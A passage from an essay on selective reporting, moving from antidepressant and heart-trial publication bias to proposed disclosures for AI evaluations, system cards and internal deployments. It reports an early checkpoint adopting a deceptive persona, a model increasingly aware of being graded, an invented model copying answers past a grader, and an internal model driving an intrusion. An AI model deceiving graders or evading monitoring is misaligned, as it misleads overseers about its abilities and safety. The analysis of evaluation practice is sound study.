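Missing trials explain only about half of that difference. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 37 of the 51, or 73%, would have looked positive. The rest of the difference comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. In each, the drug had failed to beat the placebo on the primary outcome, and the article highlighted some other, favorable result. Nine of the articles left out the primary result.

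The published articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues compared effect sizes, meaning the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials, so the drugs did work better than a placebo, but it was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher. The FDA's own figures for the published trials give 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials added about 0.06 and favorable reporting of the published ones about 0.04. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs, so even a doctor who knew the average couldn't have corrected for it when choosing between two of them.

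The FDA's file made this measurement possible because it contains plans as well as results. A company has to specify in advance how it will collect and analyze the data, then submit the results of that analysis and the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. A list of trials would have been enough to find the 23 unpublished ones, but spotting the 11 misleading articles required knowing what each trial was supposed to measure.

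Turner and colleagues studied only drugs that the FDA had approved, so a drug that failed all its trials wouldn't appear in their data. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit their bad results or journals had rejected them.

### Newer antidepressants

In 2004, a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many US trials and required sponsors to post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov.

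*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of the trials positive (15 of 30), and journals had reported all 15 accurately. Journals had also accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. As a percentage of the effect size, inflation fell less sharply, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect.

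Of the eight unsuccessful trials that journals didn't report accurately, six were never published. The company published the other two only as a combined analysis, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. That change made the combined result positive.

The paper's list of trials contains some evidence that registration helped. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, journals accurately reported six of the eight with a public registry number, but only one of the seven without. The other six unregistered trials were unpublished. But five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a decision by one company could explain most of the pattern.

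Turner and colleagues think the new policies played a major part in the improvement, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which probably made them harder to leave unpublished without anyone noticing.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much larger change. It examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, each funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) and costing over $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

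Registration could have this effect because researchers who must name their primary outcome in advance can't pick one afterward that succeeded by luck. A trial that measures many things has many chances of such a success. Suppose a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance, the usual standard, of showing a significant benefit on any one measure. If the researchers record ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With 20 measures, it is about 40%.

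Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main findings, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials. The upper figure is 56%, almost the same as the rate before 2000. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, though some of the secondary benefits may have been real.

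Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't prove what caused the drop. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could equally explain it. Routine treatment of heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

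The later trials also relied less on intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. By a rough count from the paper's lists, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used such a measure to judge the treatment, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But this explains only part of the drop, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

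The timing of registration is also a problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Those trials were registered after they started but before they were published, so registration can't have committed the researchers to their outcomes from the outset. Some may have fixed their outcomes in private plans.

### Papers accepted before the results

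Psychology journals have tried a stricter remedy called a Registered Report. Before any results exist, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal, which reviews them and decides whether to publish the study. This removes the journal's reason to prefer positive results and much of the researchers' reason to search for them.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The standard error of the second figure is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

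The 96% is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis in those papers were true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. But ordinary papers might not show a 44% rate without selection, because authors choose the format and may choose it for riskier ideas or for repeating findings they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues conclude only that less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

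### Outcomes that change after registration

Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

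Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the standard. The articles reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without disclosing that these weren't in the plan.

The 87% figure probably overstates the problem, because a single undisclosed secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also didn't assess whether the changes made the treatments look better. They cite an earlier review in which changed outcomes favored significant results in about half of the trials that researchers could check.

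The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors didn't seem to understand the standard they had endorsed. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

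Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. Only 29 of the trials had a public plan from before the trial began, so for many of the others the team had to rely on the shorter registry entry. Goldacre and colleagues also added two outcomes to their own study after it had started and said so in the article, as CONSORT requires.

### Missing results and unpaid fines

US law gives the sponsors of many drug and device trials a year after completion to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2026, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this requirement had no results posted there. On March 30, it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers.

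According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the law exempts most of them, including the earliest trials of new drugs in people, from this duty.

The fine can reach $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, 2026), so a sponsor a year late could owe about $3.7 million, but the FDA rarely goes beyond a warning. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The public list of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fines as of July 2026. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). When a campaign group petitioned for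 tougher enforcement, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who follow the agency, think companies do this in a limited number of cases. In their experience, results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible.

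French figures give the lawyers some support. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that private-sector sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of trials they completed in 2021, compared with 21% for public-sector sponsors, which have no share price to protect. The cause matters because neglect should lose good and bad results about equally, which wastes evidence but biases it less than deliberate suppression would. The FDA's announcement didn't break down the missing trials by result, so the size of the bias is unknown.

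A legal requirement to report trial results may increase reporting even when it is poorly enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 trials, and that 19% had produced no public results of any kind after five years. The study compares the 46% with 77% for trials covered by US reporting mandates. The two groups differ in other ways, such as who runs the trials, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

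### What carries over to AI

Before it has the scores, an AI developer could give an outside body a list of the tests it starts on any model it may release. Readers could then ask how the published results compare with the rest, as Turner and colleagues did. Some of the data for this comparison exists, because METR received scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 on many more benchmarks than the card's general capabilities chapter covers. But Anthropic supplied those scores after running the tests, so unlike the FDA's file, they aren't guaranteed to be complete.

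A list wouldn't be enough, because the 11 misleading antidepressant articles all described trials that the FDA knew about. A developer would also need to specify in advance the checkpoint, harness, reasoning effort and grading rule for each important test, and what score would change its decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires the developer, at a minimum, to state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it had registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Stating those results would answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have counted as crossing Anthropic's biological weapons threshold.

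Deadlines would have to be much shorter than in medicine because developers replace their models quickly. Penalties would also have to be more believable. Journals got a quick response in 2005 by refusing to publish unregistered trials, whereas the threat of large FDA fines seems to have had less effect because the agency doesn't impose them.

Other parts of the medical system depend on trials being slow and expensive. A drug company can't secretly run a large heart trial ten times and register the one that worked, but an AI developer can run a test overnight, look at the score and register a plan for it the next morning. A registration date is therefore weak evidence unless the developer couldn't have run the test earlier, for example because the model hadn't finished training or an outside group was holding the questions.

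Another difference is the number of tests. A developer that ran 50 benchmarks on each of 100 checkpoints would have 5,000 results. At COMPare's pace of one to seven hours each, checking them by hand would take at least 5,000 hours. Software could do much of this checking, since AI tests already leave logs. Developers could also reasonably register only the tests that will support a claim in the system card or a decision to release, and keep the logs of the rest for auditors.

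AI testers also devise many of their tests after an evaluation has begun, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with its mathematics model. A rule that allowed only planned tests would have kept those tests out of the published evidence. CONSORT's approach suits AI testing better because researchers can add an outcome at any time if they label it as an addition.

Preregistration is also more useful for the reassuring results in a system card than for the bad news. If a model breaks into a real company's systems, the result shows that it can, whether or not anyone planned the test. But when testers find nothing wrong, readers need to know how many tests they ran and what would have counted as a failure.

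Publishing a plan can spoil an AI test because the questions may end up in a model's training data. Drug trials have no close parallel to this problem. The third-party option in STREAM would avoid it, as would publishing the passing score and grading rule while keeping the questions private.

### Preregistered AI evaluations

A few researchers have preregistered studies of AI models, though *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. That paper studied how a model's harness, or scaffold, affects its safety scores. The researchers registered 29 ways the analysis could vary, such as the scoring method. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million combinations. They found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

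They also decided in advance to conclude that a scaffold made no practical difference only if they could show that its effect was within 2 percentage points either way. Safety claims often take this form, since a developer wants to show that a change did no harm. A developer that doesn't set a limit beforehand can look at the result and then decide that the difference is too small to matter.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to stop researchers from trying a test before they register it. The team first ran two tasks on 14 existing models with 11 configurations each, which gave it 154 combinations per task to choose from. On March 25, 2026, it registered its final method and a rule that future models would qualify if they were mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released after that date. Six models qualified.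 The team treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the real test and labeled the other five as exploratory follow-ups.

The method works for outsiders because they can't use a model before its release. A developer can, so it would have to register its plan before training produces a usable checkpoint and keep the registered test out of training.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes extending preregistration to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Before deciding whether to deploy a model, developers would register the kinds of harm they will look for, how they will sample, the lowest failure rate they want to be able to detect, and their criteria for the decision. The failure rate determines how much testing they need. If a developer registered a rate of one failure in 1,000 attempts but ran only 300, it couldn't present a clean result as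 a success, because 300 attempts would have only a 26% chance of revealing a failure at that rate.

AI journals and conferences don't currently require preregistration, and *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that they should. It acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites Prep-Eval, a more specific protocol by Carro and colleagues for registering and reporting AI evaluations. A requirement at journals and conferences would affect academic researchers first. Developers publish system cards themselves, so no editor can reject one for lacking a registered plan.

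## Disclosures that would correct each bias

A developer that did not register an evaluation plan in advance can still publish enough afterward for readers to correct for selection. Few reports disclose that much today, and many omit even the details readers need to interpret the scores.

### What current reports leave out

The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards*, which combined public records on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). A program checked each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method for the settings needed to rerun the test. Every test needed at least the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests in which the model uses tools also needed details such as the harness and the limits on each run.

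Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. On 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none. Part of this gap may arise because the database takes some results from leaderboards, which can drop details that a developer gave in a footnote.

The researchers also scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields, including its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had about three of them (10.7%). For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely compare two sources. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Chance could explain some of these differences. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from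 Canada's federal industry department, calculates that a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each card's reporting of chemical and biological tests against *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard they had helped to write, which gives one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Two of them usually judged each test independently, then all three settled any disagreements and invited the companies to respond.

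At most 23 of the standard's 28 criteria can apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Between them, the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23. But the best-documented test in Anthropic's card met only 11 of 23, and none of Google's met more than 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another. No card gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have changed its conclusion. All three cards predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so the figures don't describe today's cards or the whole industry.

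*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) checked 186 release reports and 183 later sources for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labor behind training data. Developers covered these subjects sparsely, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly but couldn't measure what only the developer knows, such as its costs. In interviews, developers admitted they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them.

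A fourth survey, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information about the context of testing. The average score was 0.86 overall, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

All of these surveys start from published documents, so they can count missing details but can't detect results that a developer left out. A developer could run ten tests, hide the nine worst, document the tenth perfectly and still get full marks for that test. Reuel and colleagues could establish that a report didn't cover privacy, but not whether the developer had tested for privacy and withheld a result it disliked. To correct for selection, readers need to know about the choices and results behind the published score.

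### The version tested and the number tried

A developer should name the checkpoint behind each result and describe how it differs from the released model, including any later training, the safeguards that were active, and both versions' scores on some of the same tests. These details would correct results that overstate or understate the released model's capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, so METR's results could make the released model look more capable than it is.

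In each section of its September 2026 card, Anthropic already states whether it tested Fable or Mythos. Outside groups tested "different iterations of the model", some with harmlessness training and some without, so their results also need labels identifying the iteration tested.

A developer could most easily evade this disclosure by calling a checkpoint "representative" without showing the comparison. It could also compare the two versions only on tests that the later training was unlikely to affect, so the comparison should use the tests that supported the decision to release the model. The comparison also needs enough questions. With 500 shared questions, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer can rule out a gap of much more than 4 points but not a gap of 2. Rerunning an automated test is easy, but repeating a trial with human experts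 could delay a launch.

For a headline result, the developer should also publish the number of variants and runs it scored, along with every score. Readers could then use the spread to estimate how much of the top score's lead was luck. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a research finding that holds on three out of three models has much stronger support than one that holds on three out of six. If a useless method has a 50% chance of appearing to work on each model, it will appear to work on all of three models 12.5% of the time, but on at least three of six models 66% of the time.

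A confidence interval can't replace a count of the scores the developer chose from. ISED recommends intervals for almost all evaluations, and they show how much a score might change with different questions. But if the developer chose the highest of ten scores, the interval is centered too high.

Developers could manipulate the count by leaving out early experiments or adding bad variants. Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 70%, measured with a standard error of 2 points. If the developer adds two failed runs that scored 50%, the shrinkage formula attributes over 90% of the winner's lead to real ability, although the original ten differ only by luck. Readers would need every score, not just the average and standard deviation, to notice the two failures and set them aside. Publishing the full list takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has the scores.

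### Standard settings beside the best ones

Launch posts often give only a model's best result. A fairer report would also include the score at default settings, and both scores for any competing model. *EvalCards* has separate columns for "zero-shot" results, in which the prompt contains no worked examples, and results from other kinds of prompting. In its sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, none of the ten tests has a score in both columns. Readers can see which results are missing, but someone still has to run those tests.

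The choice of setting can also hide a rise in risk. For the o3 card, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required picking every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version may have been too close to the ceiling to show the improvement. OpenAI had no standard version to follow, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out.

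A developer could evade this disclosure by making an expensive setting the default for the test and a cheaper one the default for customers, so it should report results at the setting most customers use. This requires at least one extra run per test, which takes little compute for multiple-choice questions but can take a lot when a model works for hours on each task.

### The history of a passing score

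Publishing results from intermediate checkpoints, and what changed between them, would show how often a model failed before it passed. Readers could then check the suspicion raised in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that developers keep training until enough tests pass.

Anthropic has published some of this information, including two findings that are unflattering to the company. The Claude 4 card, in a passage Willison quotes, describes an early checkpoint that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI. For its June 2026 Mythos 5 card, Anthropic measured how often the model showed awareness of being graded and found that this increased during training.

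A developer could still select among checkpoints by publishing only the bad results that it later fixed, which would make every problem look solved. It could also test early versions informally and keep no record. A rule requiring developers to report every scheduled run of a few named tests would be harder to evade than a general promise to report "notable" findings. The main drawback is that some readers will blame the released model for the faults of an early one. A chart that marks the released version would help.

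Developers should also mark which results are held out, and state how many times they have run each of those tests.

Developers can get a held-out result without writing new questions by splitting the ones they have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had only one set of 100 prompts for both choosing among eight checkpoints of each trained model and reporting scores. The paper therefore split the prompts randomly in half 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other, and found that choosing on the full set had not inflated the reported scores. For one model, this procedure chose step 125 of training in 156 of the 200 splits, but the paper reported step 25, which had scored slightly lower in the selection test. Because the paper disclosed this exception, readers can see that it probably didn't inflate the result.

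This method takes little work, but it detects only the inflation that comes from choosing a checkpoint. Both halves contain the same kind of prompt, so a model trained to handle such prompts would do well on each. Detecting that problem requires new test material, which takes more work. ISED suggests that impartial outside bodies hold back a large share of each test, partly because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training data. If the developer runs the held-back portion itself, readers have to trust that it did so only once.

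### Random transcripts and dated corrections

System cards usually illustrate a model's behavior with examples chosen by staff. A random sample of transcripts, the full records of what the model did in a test, would show what is typical and let readers find scoring errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that checking responses against their scores revealed a programming error, which had created a false gap of 48 percentage points on a test of factual recall. A missing formatting step had made a score on another test appear to be 0%.

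A random sample of 100 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of them. If the fault affects only one in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Random transcripts are therefore good for catching common grading errors but poor for catching rare misbehavior, so the developer should also publish the worst cases it found, labeled as such.

The sample also depends on the collection it comes from. In one study, OpenAI drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and had a model write a new final reply to each. The people who shared their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and some chats are years old, so OpenAI compared the results with recent private use. A developer that draws transcripts only from its easiest tests should not present them as typical of all its testing.

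A developer could evade the disclosure by drawing new samples until it found a clean one. An outsider could prevent this by supplying the random numbers that select the sample after the tests are finished. Reading the records also takes time. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had too many transcripts to review by hand, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known forms of cheating to look for.

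Publishing full records can also affect models later trained on them. Anthropic thought the early Claude 4 checkpoint had probably picked up its deceptive persona from training on transcripts that researchers had released. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the full records only to vetted reviewers, or by adding marker text that helps AI companies keep them out of training data.

The easiest of these disclosures is a dated log of corrections, which Anthropic and OpenAI already keep. On June 25, 2026, 16 days after publishing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. It also admitted that it had described a grading change it hadn't yet made when it ran the test. Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card after one day because the quotation had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

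Such a log is most useful when it includes the old text, the new text and the reason for the change. One entry for Mythos 5 lists only "a minor error" in the description of a chart, so readers can't judge whether it was minor. If the earlier editions stayed online, readers could compare the two versions.

The log should also record changes to the tests. OpenAI explains in its 2026 system card, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, that it merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed its "violence" test "gore". Without that note, someone comparing two cards might conclude that OpenAI had dropped some tests.

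A log corrects only the mistakes that someone finds and the developer acknowledges. *EvalCards* therefore proposes that developers name a team to handle challenges, publish the criteria it will use, and set deadlines for responding.

### Reports on a fixed calendar

None of these disclosures helps if a model never gets a report. Publishing reports on a fixed schedule, regardless of releases, would cover models that the developer is holding back or using only internally. The most detailed proposal, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), is for a separate report on internal models at least every 90 days, and sooner if the developer significantly changes how it uses them.

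They define an internal model by the work it does. The term covers any model that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the developer's core systems, even if the public can use the same model. The table gives examples from their four categories, with the main concern a developer might have about each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main concern |
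|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; differences from public models; share of computing time | Rivals learn about research plans |
| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work experts review | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of alignment tests | Reveals weaknesses to attackers |
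| Governance | Who has access; forbidden uses; planned responses to bad behavior | Embarrassing if the controls are weak |

For capabilities, developers would publish scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks) and SWE-bench Pro. They would do this at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to run reliably and that the best models may be approaching the maximum score, so developers would need to replace the tests periodically.

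With reports every 90 days, a model that staff began using just after one report could go unmentioned for almost three months. By then, the last report would understate the frontier by a factor of about 1.6 or 2.0, depending on which of METR's two estimates of how fast ability doubles applies. The rule about major updates should shorten the delay, but developers would decide what counts as major and could split a large improvement into several small ones.

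Under the proposal, the public would get a summary with sensitive parts removed, and regulators and independent evaluators such as METR would get the rest through secure channels. For example, a developer could tell the public that its models write training data, and tell an evaluator which systems those models work on and how much freedom the models have. It could also tell regulators right away how an internal model relates to its public ones, then publish this after a short delay.

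For now, Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what goes into each version. This would again allow selective reporting, because a company could put its good results in the summary and its bad ones in the confidential report. An outside evaluator who had read both could publicly confirm that the summary was fair. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a report is hard to verify without access to the models.

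If developers won't accept the whole list, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think cost little:

- the worrying behaviors the developer monitors, and its planned responses
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- the safety measures in place
- the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and how

Regular benchmark scores aren't among the four, although they would show better than a general description how far the public record lags behind. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many models a developer was using internally, but gave this lower priority. That number is one of the most important for correcting survivorship bias, because without it readers can't tell whether a report covers every model.

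The definition also excludes any model that the developer abandoned before giving it real work. It might also have excluded OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which drove the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model was being tested at the time. A list of every large training run, with one line on how each ended, would cover both.

### One claim rewritten

In this invented example, a company called Northgate announces, "Heron 2 scores 79% on PatchTest, ahead of Osprey's 75%." PatchTest is a set of 200 programming tasks, and Osprey is a rival's model. The table shows what a full disclosure might contain.

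| Subject | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Version | The 79% came from a checkpoint of May 4. The public version of May 20 had further safety training. |
| Number tried | Northgate tested eight variants, which scored 79, 76, 73, 73, 72, 71, 71 and 69%. |
| Settings | Heron 2 used maximum effort and Northgate's harness. Osprey's 75% came from the standard harness at default effort. With Northgate's settings, Osprey scored 78%. |
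| Earlier checkpoints | Heron 2 scored 61% in March and 70% in April, and staff used these results to guide training. |
| Held-out tasks | On 200 new tasks with Northgate's harness, the public Heron 2 scored 75% at maximum effort and 70% at default effort. Osprey scored 76% and 72%. |
| Transcripts | In two of 50 random transcripts, Heron 2 copied the answer from a later version of the program, and the grader accepted it. |

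Someone who read only the announcement would expect Heron 2 to solve 79% of similar tasks and to beat Osprey by four points. The list of variants shows that the eight scores average 73% and have a variance of 10. On 200 shared tasks, chance differences between variants account for a variance of about 5, so roughly half of the winner's six-point lead over the average is real. This lowers the estimate for Heron 2 from 79% to 76%.

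The matched settings remove most of Heron 2's advantage, since Osprey scored 78% under the same conditions. The new tasks are the best evidence, because they were run on the public version and weren't used to train the model or choose the variant. Osprey leads by one point at maximum effort and two at default effort. The standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so the test can't show which model is better, and a customer could reasonably choose on price.

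The transcripts leave some doubt about both models. Two cases of copying in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, and Osprey may have copied answers too. Northgate's original sentence contained two accurate scores, but most customers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Objections from developers

Competitors could learn from some of these disclosures, though they would learn less from test scores than from training methods. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal research could push rivals to speed up their own research. But companies already publish sensitive figures when they choose to. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. If even a score would reveal too much, the developer can delay publishing it or give it to an outside evaluator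 first.

Some test materials could help people do harm. ISED advises evaluators to keep working jailbreaks and dangerous questions out of public reports, but to share them with trusted governments and with developers who can fix the problem. The public would still learn how the testers built and checked the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with details such as the name of a pathogen removed. They also give developers credit for information withheld for security reasons if an outsider confirms it. Most disclosures that correct selection, such as the number of variants tested or the date of a checkpoint, are harmless to publish.

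The workload is harder to estimate. Charnock and colleagues didn't calculate the cost of their proposal, though they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list all its internal models. According to *Evaluation Cards*, documentation filled in by hand has not been widely adopted, so the project collects its information automatically. Developers could also extract information automatically from their test logs. New held-out tests and repeated expert trials would still be expensive, so it makes sense to require them only for results that support a headline claim or a release decision.

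The most difficult problem is that companies may suffer for being honest. When OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, eWeek made this a main theme of an article on why the model was "So Controversial". A company that had never measured the change would have avoided the criticism. Charnock and colleagues also warn that developers who must publish what they find may stop looking closely.

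A standard reporting form would help, because a blank would count against a company that hadn't run the test. *Evaluation Cards* works this way, displaying missing fields without giving grades. Confidential reviews may also make companies more willing to look for problems, though customers learn less from them. Neither remedy works on a company that refuses to take part, so voluntary disclosure will always put the most candid developers at some disadvantage. A rule covering every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, provided outsiders could check whether a claim of "no other variants tested" was true.

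## Legal duties and outside checks

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that make the largest AI developers report on the risks of their models. None of them requires developers to list every variant they train or every test they run, so a developer can obey all the rules and still choose which results outsiders see. Independent reviewers could fill some of the gaps, but developers usually decide who reviews them and on what terms.

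### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it excludes even highly capable models trained with less. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

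A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it makes a new or substantially modified model available to outsiders, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Because the law requires only a summary, the developer doesn't have to disclose the number of attempts behind a result or the scores of earlier checkpoints.

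Developers send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments, but legislators removed that duty, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The summaries are usually due every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what information about internal models the summaries should contain.

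If the law covered Claude Mythos Preview, it did not require Anthropic to publish anything about the model until April 7, 2026, when the company gave selected organizations access. Staff had been using the model since February 24. The law would never require a transparency report for a model like OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company never meant to release. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

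The law's strongest provision against selective reporting is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ran ten tests of a model's weapons capabilities and presented the lowest score as its result might well violate this ban. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it doesn't cover flattering coding scores. The state attorney general would also have to learn about the other nine tests. Employees are the most likely source, and according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), the law gives them extra protection if they report violations. Legislators removed that protection for contractors, although contractors sometimes do the testing.

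Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

Developers can redact trade secrets from their public documents, although the law firm ZwillGen warns that excessive redaction could undercut the disclosures. The law requires developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Readers therefore learn more from a redacted result than from one the developer left out.

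A company can also limit its duties by promising less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding commitments on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the framework was necessary for flexibility and that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both points can be true. The law penalizes a company for breaking its published framework, which gives every developer a reason to keep firm commitments out of it.

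### New York's RAISE Act

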